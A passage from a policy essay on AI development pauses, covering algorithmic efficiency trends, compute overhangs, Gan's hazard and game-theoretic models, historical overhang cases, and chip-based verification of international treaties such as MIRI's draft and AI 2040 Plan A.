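| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, for equal accuracy in predicting text | about 3 times | 2 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier of capability | about 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the most efficient methods | about 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | about 10 times | 2 to 50 |
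| MIRI | Reproducing a capability that someone already has | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |

The MIRI range belongs to Scher's overall expectation of twentyfold.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a government bans training runs of that size to keep anyone else from reaching it. The compute needed would then fall like this:

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
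|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁰ |

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, 750 of them, about the threshold in America's new rule on remote access, would need more than four years for the original training run. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips would need 57 days to match that run. If they became six times as efficient each year, the chips would need about a week. Real training runs do not reach full speed, so the times would be longer, but a facility of that size would have become large enough to do the training.

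The bottom row is hard to believe. It implies a 216,000-fold gain in three years, though Scher's own forecast covered only one. The 2024 estimate, extended back to 2014, implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years. Ho and colleagues reported no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they warned that their work gives no strong reason to think that very small training runs can match much larger ones.

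A government could lower the threshold each year, but it would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve. If it cut the limit threefold a year while the compute needed for a capability fell sixfold, then after three years developers could reach that capability with an eighth of the permitted compute. A lower threshold would also catch many more training runs, including harmless ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Lisa Thiergart conclude that the amount of compute under monitoring must either grow over time or be large from the start. They add that chips deliver about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, which would more than halve the price of a training run in three years.

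### Would these rates hold in a pause?

All of these rates come from years in which the frontier was advancing quickly. Some of what drove them would stop in a pause.

Part of the measured progress in algorithms may come from training at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared the transformer, now the standard design, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the gain would be more than 20,000 times. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72% of all the gains the researchers measured, on a logarithmic scale. If a few designs that improve with size explain most of the progress, a cap that stops training runs from growing would also stop much of the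 progress in efficiency. However, the experiments were tiny, and the largest figure depends on extending the trend by about five orders of magnitude.

Better training data may account for much of the rest, including text written by stronger models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed 3% of the compute. This kind of learning from a teacher model, called distillation, could continue during a pause as long as the teacher stayed on sale or its weights were public. But distillation does not by itself take a developer past the frontier, so the high rates for catching up apply to reproducing existing models. A developer trying to pass the ceiling would depend on the slower progress measured at the frontier, perhaps three- to tenfold a year. The compute needed to match today's best capabilities could therefore fall very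 quickly, even if the next level required large amounts for much longer.

Holding compute constant would probably not stop frontier progress either. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that frontier models improved by 0.55 units of capability a year, and that better methods alone would have supplied about 0.3 of that. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are roughly one unit apart, so developers limited to today's compute would need about three and a half years for another step of that size, instead of two. The estimate for methods alone ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the delay could be much longer or almost nothing. Epoch also observes that models improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which counts against the idea that progress depends mainly on scale.

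During a pause, companies that could not train larger models would have researchers and chips to spare, and an obvious use for both would be making permitted models more efficient. Algorithms might then improve faster during the pause, whether or not a burst of progress followed it.

### How much compute the discoveries took

Finding better methods also takes compute, so a strict enough limit might slow their discovery. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, tested this on 36 past pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. He chose these models because both companies had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original research paper and noted the capacity of the hardware. He then counted how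 many innovations fell below various limits.

If regulators had limited researchers to the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight H100 chips, researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations under either limit. The original transformer experiments took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight older chips, and a single H100 at full speed could do that many in about eleven hours. Nine of the innovations used almost no operations, because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics and need no full training run to test. But researchers tested five of these nine on hardware equivalent to between 16 and about 480 H100s, so the limit on chips would have ruled out those tests even though the limit on operations would have allowed them. Both limits together would still have allowed many of the innovations. Of the 23 for which Barnett's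 list gives hardware figures, 14 needed no more than eight H100s, and nearly all of those 14 would also have met the limit on operations.

The count gives every innovation equal weight, which makes caps look more effective than they would have been. The transformer was probably the most important innovation on the list, but it was among those that took the least compute to develop. Ho and colleagues estimate that it was worth about as much as a sevenfold increase in compute.

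However, the innovations that took little compute are mostly old. Eight on the list date from 2024, and seven of those took more than 6 × 10²² operations, far beyond the GPT-2 limit. Among the innovations that needed training runs, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett expects that if this growth continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s, and he thinks limits at those levels might slow progress. But researchers tend to use the chips they have, and with fewer they might have made the same discoveries through smaller experiments.

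The figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at full scale. These may well account for most of the compute used to improve algorithms, since frontier companies use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Under a strict cap, researchers could not easily find out which of their ideas worked in large models. This seems the best reason to think that caps would slow algorithmic progress by more than Barnett's count implies.

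Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He says the same of American export controls, because rival countries probably already have enough chips for algorithmic research.

### Limits on the research itself

Barnett therefore thinks that caps on compute need support from other measures, such as legal frameworks. Pilz and colleagues say governments may need moratoria on specific areas of research for intolerably dangerous models. The proposal to set limits by breakout time would ban research into more efficient algorithms, and a treaty could include a similar ban.

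Such a ban would be much harder to police than a limit on chips. A new method may fit on a few pages, and researchers can test many methods on a handful of machines. Once a method has spread to other developers, inspectors can't take it back. The same work also makes permitted models cheaper to run, so a ban would restrict ordinary commercial engineering. It would also need to cover many countries. Barnett's list includes innovations from Britain, Germany, Canada and Singapore as well as the United States and China, and seven of the 36 came from academic researchers.

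Companies produced the other 29, which makes the task somewhat more manageable. Governments know who the leading developers are and could require them to log their experiments and stop publishing certain results. Large tests would show up in those logs, although small ones might not. Scher and Thiergart expect AI to automate algorithmic research relatively early, which could make progress faster still. But a company that used thousands of copies of a model as researchers would need a lot of chips, which inspectors can count.

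Even a partly effective ban could gain a good deal of time. If it slowed the yearly fall in required compute from sixfold to twofold, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would still need more than 10²⁵ after three years, about 27 times as much as without the ban.

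## Whether progress piles up during a pause

If researchers keep finding better methods during a pause and factories keep making chips, they add to the overhang, the unused stock of methods and chips. This could make progress abrupt once the pause ends, and people would then have less time to deal with each new level of capability. The term "overhang" covers three different things, and a pause may increase one while reducing another.

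### What can pile up

A compute overhang consists of chips that developers could use for training but don't. It grows only if somebody keeps buying chips during the pause. Chips used for other work count too. Under the AI Futures Project's simplest proposal, companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, but they could move those chips back to training on the day the rule ended.

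An overhang of methods is a stock of ideas that researchers have found but nobody has used in a large training run, and it grows as long as people can do research. In recent years better methods have cut the compute that frontier models need for a given capability by perhaps three- to tenfold a year. Training data can pile up in a similar way. The AI Futures Project worries that a company forbidden to generate such data could have an outside firm do it with the company's model and send back the results. It therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of what their customers did. Methods and data take longer to put to use than chips, because a full training run takes months.

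People also use the word for capabilities that exist before society has adapted to them, such as hacking skills that most companies have no defence against. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, says one way it can go wrong is that built-up AI progress harms a civilisation unprepared for it. This gap grows only when capabilities advance somewhere while the public stays with older models, as happens when a company keeps training but delays its releases. When training stops everywhere, the gap shrinks, because banks, hospitals and legislatures get more time to adapt to the models they already have. It would open again only if stored chips and methods produced a burst of progress afterwards. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum age for models that help with AI research would probably narrow the gap too, because the public would usually have a model before the company's own researchers could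 use it to build the next one.

### Altman's argument for moving early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman thought it safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive soon and for the takeoff to be slow. Takeoff is the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. An early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely, he wrote, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". If chips are scarce when AGI arrives, its makers can't run huge numbers of copies or train a much larger successor straight away, but ten years later they may have enough chips to do both. The same reasoning counts against a pause if chip production continues during it.

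By 2024 Altman was trying to raise money for new chip factories, and the figure under discussion was $7 trillion. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that this contradicted Altman's own reasoning. If a chip shortage keeps the takeoff slow, someone who wants a slow takeoff should not try to end the shortage.

Commenters on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions* disagreed about whether more chips would speed up the takeoff or slow it down. One thought they would slow it down, because developers would use each new chip as it arrived and capabilities would rise steadily. Another replied with two thought experiments. If everyone on Earth hibernated for twenty years and then carried on, AGI would arrive twenty years later and the takeoff would be just as fast. If a century of progress in every field happened overnight, AGI would arrive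 the next day and the takeoff would be extremely fast. The effect of delaying or hastening AGI on takeoff speed therefore depends on whether the scarcest input keeps growing while capabilities stand still.

Compute has become far less scarce. Lovely later pointed out that in 2025 OpenAI had secured compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion. This weakens Altman's case for haste, since his own company has paid to remove the shortage that was supposed to keep the takeoff slow. But a pause in training now would be no less likely to create an overhang, because it would begin with many more chips installed than in 2023, and more would arrive under contracts that companies had already signed.

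### What a lab could do with the extra chips

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the most careful treatment of such a restart, using much the same scenario as Gan's model of a leader and a follower. As in that model, a lab at full speed needs 18 months to get from fully automating coding to building AI that outperforms the top human experts, and its compute doubles every six months. Half of that compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers.

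Suppose the lab stops for τ months while its compute goes on growing at a rate G. If it used to give a share x₀ of its compute to research, it can now repeat its old path, month for month, with a share of only

x₀ e^(−Gτ)

After a year the lab has four times as much compute, so one-eighth of it can do the work that one-half did before. In what Gan calls a replay, the lab reaches every later milestone exactly twelve months late, at its old pace, and has seven-eighths of its compute left for safety research and customers.

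The lab could instead go back to spending half its compute on research. Since the speed of research rises with the square root of its compute, the lab would start at double its old speed and make up some of the lost time. The final milestone would arrive later than it would have without the pause by

(1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γδ) − 1) e^(−γT₀)]

months, where δ is the length of the pause, T₀ is the original 18 months and γ is half the growth rate of compute, or about 0.058 a month. For a one-year pause at the start, this comes to 5.2 months, so the burst cancels more than half of the delay. Gan's formula gives the following results for pauses of other lengths:

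| Length of pause | Compute at the restart | Months to finish with half the compute on research | Share of compute needed to repeat the 18-month path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 18 | 50% |
| 6 months | 2 times | 14.4 | 25% |
| 1 year | 4 times | 11.2 | 12.5% |
| 2 years | 16 times | 6.5 | 3.1% |
| 3 years | 64 times | 3.6 | 0.8% |

The bottom row assumes that a lab forbidden to train for three years would still increase its compute 64-fold, which is hard to believe. But even a one-year pause leaves enough extra compute for a noticeable burst. Whether it happens depends on how much of the lab's compute the lab or a government decides to put back into research. If a rule held research to one-eighth of the lab's compute after a one-year pause, and lowered the share as compute grew, no burst would follow. The calculation leaves out any improvements in methods during the pause, which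 would make the lab faster on either path.

### Holding a dangerous model and moving past it

How much harm a burst would do depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, the danger per month is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, which comes from the model in use and rises as models get stronger. The step hazard, k, comes from each further increase in capability, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. During a pause, the speed of capability growth is zero, so only the state hazard remains. The cumulative hazard H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

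To isolate the effect of extra chips, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing. Total step hazard is then the same at any speed, because a lab that moves twice as fast runs twice the step danger each month for half as many months. Only the time it spends with each model changes. A one-year pause at the start means an extra year with the weakest and least dangerous model, which adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Afterwards the lab moves faster through the later and much more dangerous stages, which subtracts 0.201. The pause therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even without any progress on safety.

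A late pause, by contrast, raises the risk. If the lab stops for a year in month 15, the chance of catastrophe rises by 7.7 percentage points, to about 83%. The lab spends the year with a model that is already very dangerous, and it has only three months of development left to hurry through. A pause that begins in month 12.8 leaves the risk unchanged.

So in this model, the overhang makes an early pause safer. Without any growth in compute, the same pause would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 points. But some of Gan's assumptions favour hurrying. The main calculation stops counting danger once AI surpasses the top experts, so a lab that rushes through the last stages shortens the period of danger being counted. And if every model were equally dangerous, the pause would increase the danger no matter how fast the lab moved afterwards.

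Gan also assumes that step hazard rises exactly in proportion to speed, but there are good reasons to doubt this. A lab that doubles its pace has half as long to notice that a model is behaving badly before it trains the next one, and it can't double its experienced safety staff overnight. Suppose instead that step hazard per month rises with the square of speed. A lab at double speed would then face four times the step hazard per month for half as long, so each step would be twice as dangerous. After a one-year pause at the start, the lab in Gan's scenario would pass the first stages at twice its old speed and the last ones at about 1.35 times, so every step would be at least 35% more dangerous. Step hazard makes up half of the cumulative hazard at full speed. On a rough calculation, the extra danger would add at least 0.24 to the cumulative hazard, more than the early pause saves, so the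 pause would do harm on balance.

Gan accepts that the result could reverse in this way and credits the point to Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). According to Gan, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) also lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. The effect of an overhang on safety depends heavily on how danger varies with speed, which nobody has measured.

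### Safety knowledge piles up too

A fair account of a pause must also count the gains from safety research. In Gan's scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Gan chose that figure to match the AI Futures Project's example, in which careful regulation cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, so it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

If the lab pauses for a year at the start, moves its research compute to safety and then follows its original path, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. In a nearly identical case, the lab goes back to spending half its compute on research after the pause, and the chance falls to 20%. The burst of progress after the pause therefore adds about five percentage points to the risk, but the pause with safety work still lowers it by more than fifty.

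Much depends on whether early safety work still applies to later models. If half of its value is lost, the early pause leaves a 31% chance of catastrophe. Bostrom argues that stronger models could make safety research more productive, which is a reason to pause later. When Gan assumes that this productivity triples by the end and that half the knowledge fades, the best starting date moves to month 9.2. Starting then lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than starting immediately. Waiting too long is worse. If the productivity of safety research stays constant, even a pause that moves all research compute to safety is no longer worthwhile after month 16.7.

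The most cautious plan in the paper puts all of the lab's compute into safety research for a year. The lab then replays its old path and uses all its spare compute for more safety work. This lowers the risk to 2%, but customers get nothing for 30 months. A version that gives up less value spends seven and a half months on safety research, then puts 21% of compute into capability research, 40% into safety and 39% into serving customers. It leaves an 8% risk and loses about 4% of the value of five years' services, though customers lose about half of the value in the first two years. The growth in compute that makes a burst possible also makes these plans feasible.

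### Other technologies that stopped and started

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for an overhang in the history of other technologies, and his short answer was no.

He looked for steady improvement, then a halt, then unusually fast growth back to the old trend. The halt had to come from outside the technology, such as from a law or a war, and the later growth had to come from an input that had kept improving during the halt. He went through several hundred graphs, using 21 case studies from his own group and a Santa Fe Institute database with 135 entries, most of them on costs and production.

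The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until a car with a jet engine broke the record in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. The record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Few people spend much money on breaking this record, so Heninger suspects that in a more important field someone would have tried a jet engine sooner.

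Optical cables look more like an overhang on a graph, because their capacity stalled and then caught up with the trend. The stall happened because the next generation of cables needed three design changes to work together. Record energies in particle accelerators also slowed and sped up as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. No outside ban held back either technology.

Heninger then looked at an actual ban, the US prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. During those years, American industry became more productive and other countries kept brewing and distilling. He could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. He also considered nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until safety rules tightened and costs rose. People who want looser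 rules hope that costs might fall tenfold, back to their 1960s level. Nobody expects nuclear power to become a million times cheaper, as it would if the old trend had continued unseen while the rules were in place.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans tend to last, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. When a ban does end, some of the restrictions usually stay. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar the following year, and the rules are still stricter than they were before 1974. A ban also scares off investors, and skilled people move to other fields and may not come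 back. Progress in the input to the banned technology may slow too, because that technology was one of the main sources of demand for it.

The evidence is thin, because very few of Heninger's hundreds of graphs involve an outside force that stopped a technology and was later fully removed. The study therefore shows mainly that clean restarts are rare, which offers some reassurance about overhangs but little to anyone who wants a pause to be temporary. AI also differs from his examples because customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause, so investors would have less reason to leave. Heninger concludes that an overhang is possible but that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower pace. That seems about right for a pause of many years but too confident for a one-year pause with a fixed end date, when staff would stay and chips already on order would still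 arrive.

### How much would accumulate

Rough numbers can illustrate Heninger's point about demand. In Gan's scenario, a company that moved its research compute to customers could serve about twice as much demand as before. If demand doubles every six months, the company might need no new chips for the first six months. If its compute only doubled over a one-year pause instead of quadrupling, research would restart at about 1.4 times its old speed instead of twice.

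Companies that expected the pause to end might also stock up on more chips than their customers needed, especially if they thought their rivals were doing so. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule, but notes that a lab restricted to a fixed share of its compute for research could buy more compute to regain its speed. More efficient ways to run existing models would also add to the overhang, since each chip would do more work. A regulator who wanted to keep the overhang small would have to watch purchases as well as training runs.

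How many new methods build up during a pause depends on how strict the pause is. If all compute had to serve customers, researchers could still think and publish, but they could run hardly any experiments and would not learn which ideas worked at scale. A looser rule that limited only the size of training runs would let them test many ideas in small models. More methods would then be ready when the limit ended, though developers would already have used some of them in the permitted models.

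### Ending a pause without a burst

Progress would come in a burst only if the restrictions ended suddenly. A pause could instead give way to continuous limits, such as the AI Futures Project's minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which the government would adjust as it measured capabilities. Developers would then never be able to use at once everything they had accumulated.

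In Gan's model, when continuous limits hold research to 7.7% of compute, the lab needs 30 months to finish instead of 18, and it spends longer with every model, including the most dangerous ones. If safety research achieved nothing, this would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. If safety research works, the limits lower the risk by 15 to 71 points across ten sets of assumptions about that research, compared with 21 to 68 points for a one-year pause with safety work. Neither approach is clearly better, so the choice between them may come down to which one a government could enforce for longer.

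Gradual release works only while somebody can still enforce it. Gan cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. The worst ending would be a collapse of the agreement, because governments that had just fallen out would have strong reason to use all their chips. A reader who debated Lovely's essay had a similar fear about capping training runs at 10²⁶ operations. The reader thought that if the cap lasted a decade or more, a rogue developer could easily break it and suddenly build a far more powerful model than anyone else had.

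Governments could try to ensure that stored chips would not survive the collapse of a pause agreement. Carlsmith mentions that countries might cooperate to build data centres that would be open to attack if cooperation broke down. This would be mutually assured compute destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A government that broke the agreement could not count on keeping its chips, so it would gain less by hoarding them. But both sides would have to leave some of their most valuable machines exposed, and a government that misread the other's intentions might attack without cause. Researchers would also still remember their methods after the chips were destroyed. Limiting chip production would reduce the overhang without such a threat, but governments would have to start long before an agreement was in danger of collapse.

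## International agreements to pause by controlling chips

If the United States paused alone, its rivals would probably catch up in seven months to a year. People who want a longer pause therefore want those rivals to pause too. If the United States and China both paused, the gap between them would stay the same. Opponents of a joint pause would then have to argue that China would never sign an agreement, or would sign and cheat.

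Nobody outside a laboratory can watch its models improve, which is why the Dossier predicts cheating, but most draft agreements would rely on counting chips instead.

### Why chips

Chips are much easier to track than training methods. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses ASML's machines to make nearly all the advanced AI chips used outside China, and three companies make most of the fast memory those chips need. A government with access to these companies' records would know roughly how many chips exist and who bought them.

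Large data centres are also hard to hide. One with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 150 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city. It therefore has heavy power lines and a cooling plant, and satellites can detect its heat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the plan it describes, estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares two ways of checking where chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start immediately, but they would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves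 that the chip is within a certain distance. This is less intrusive but depends on tamper-proof chips.

Inspectors also need to know whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Chips training a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, far more than chips answering customers' questions, so inspectors could limit or measure the traffic between machines. They could also ask the operator for a log of its work, rerun random pieces of it on machines that both sides trust, and compare the results. To do that, they would need access to the model, which is what the operator most wants to keep secret. Rivals have often rejected arms control because the access needed to verify compliance would also help the other side spy on them.

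### The MIRI draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to write such rules. It borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The fullest version so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four members of MIRI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous progress until the world can continue safely, while people keep using existing AI applications.

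The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and let inspectors monitor them. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training run in 2022 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the limit, so the ban would be much stricter than a ceiling at the current frontier.

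Anyone with a group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a registered facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a group of chips small enough to escape registration could not do a forbidden run quickly. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published to accompany two MIRI leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls such numbers best guesses. The limits would have to fall over time, since better algorithms let a run of the same size produce a stronger model.

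The draft restricts research for the same reason. It prohibits work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as a method for training one model on many small groups of chips in different cities, none of them large enough to require registration. Governments would enforce the ban through their own laws and check on one another through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers. The research ban is the weakest part of the design, because researchers could have developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's study with eight H100s or fewer, well below the registration limit.

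In 2025 Scher and colleagues believed that their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they warned that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will did not yet exist. Both warnings matter more a year later, because people have since published better methods and stronger open-weight models. The annotated treaty advises governments against beginning with smaller steps that keep a later halt possible, because its drafters doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

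### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a detailed story about the next fourteen years. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when AI companies would otherwise have built it, to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". He wants the economic benefits of AI and thinks people will get them only if they avoid the risks.

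The United States and China reach their agreement in 2029. Each publicly declares its chips and data centres, and all new training runs stop while the two countries negotiate the detailed rules. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, a licensing system controls who gets new chips, and each country installs monitoring devices in the other's facilities. Training then takes place only in audited clusters. Developers must publish their research, so that no company can hide a dangerous breakthrough and no government can secretly train a model to be loyal to it. In 2035, when AI has reached the level of the top human experts, frontier development stops until 2040.

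*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons why the AI Futures Project did not propose a complete and permanent halt, which it calls Plan S. Such a halt would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment in world politics. It also could not stop every secret project, and the longer it lasted, the more likely it is that one would succeed.

The MIRI draft would limit dangerous research, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would make it public. Publication makes cheating easier to spot, because a company with an unexplained advantage would stand out, but it also closes the gap between the leading developer and the rest. By 2035 the United States and China might have almost equally good models. That should please the Chinese government, but each country would have less time to react if the other cheated.

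### Undeclared chips and countries that refuse

Both plans allow for cheating. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would check each country's declarations against chipmakers' sales records and intelligence agencies' findings, and they could demand to visit a suspicious site. Plan A considers a secret Chinese data centre under a hydroelectric dam, where it would have its own power supply, and concludes that it would probably fail. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimates that the two countries could declare about 99% of all compute. He thinks that a secret project using smuggled chips would fall further and further behind.

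Tracing 98.5% of chips would not by itself make a forbidden run impossible. Governments would still lose track of 150,000 chips for every ten million. That many H100s running together at full speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight days, a hundred times what the MIRI draft allows for any run. A cheat would first have to get hold of the chips and bring them together without anyone noticing, which would be much harder than owning a few hundred of them.

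Kokotajlo's reply is strongest while legal development continues, as it does in Plan A until 2035, because a project with 1% of the chips cannot keep up with one that has most of the rest. But during the five-year freeze, the legal projects make no progress. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a secret project with 1% of the world's chips would work at about a tenth of full speed and make about six months of full-speed progress over the five years. That would be worrying but probably not decisive, as long as the other countries could restart quickly.

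Both plans rely on the two leading powers to deal with countries that refuse to join. The annotated treaty would let members begin with trade restrictions and move on to sabotage or, in the last resort, an armed attack on a facility where somebody was trying to build superintelligence, even in a non-member country. Plan A assumes that if the United States and China agree, they can bring in the rest of the world. That is plausible for most countries, because they could not build large data centres without chips from the few suppliers that the two powers could influence, and existing chips wear out or become outdated within several years. A country that had already stockpiled chips would be harder to bring in, and one with nuclear weapons much harder.

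Neither plan can compel the United States or China to take part. If one refused, the other could still slow its own developers and hold a smaller coalition together through chip controls, but it would again be using up any lead it had.

### Gan's game

Gan asks whether two rivals would choose to sign such an agreement and then keep to it. In the game, each country either pauses or advances. Survival is worth 1 to a country and control over the future is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development costs an advancing country 0.8 and a pausing one 0.2. A country's payoff is its chance of survival multiplied by what it would then have, minus the cost:

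| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses and the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since a country gets more by advancing whether its rival pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each.

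Monitoring can change the choice. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat at an average rate of m times a month and that the other country has w months in which a discovery would still be useful. The chance of catching the cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). If that happens, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

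2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a window of twelve months, m has to be at least 0.032, and inspectors would catch a cheat in time only about 32% of the time. This is enough because a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds but loses 1.5 if it fails.

Each country will accept monitoring only if it costs no more than the country gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of m, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains from cooperating.

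### Why the time to respond shrinks

The window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. Gan uses the same six-month lead and twelve-month catch-up time as before. Both countries' models stay the same during the pause, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so the later a follower starts cheating, the less time it will need to reach the leader's level.

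| Month of the pause | Window in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Each country's payoff after paying for it | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile in month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. The gap between the two countries' models is then exactly as wide as when the pause began, so a government that watched only the models would see no warning.

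Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of every six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
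| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's early progress instead of 81% | 8.0 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Month 31.8 is not quite a breaking point. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 the time left is shorter than the catch-up time, so a cheater could not overtake before the scheduled restart. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement therefore holds for as long as cheating could be worthwhile.

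Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. In Gan's model of the physical danger, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month mutual pause and the development that follows by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less attractive, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. The two countries would have to show each other their safety programmes as well as their chips, but safety work may be easier to share than capability research because neither government gains much by keeping it secret.

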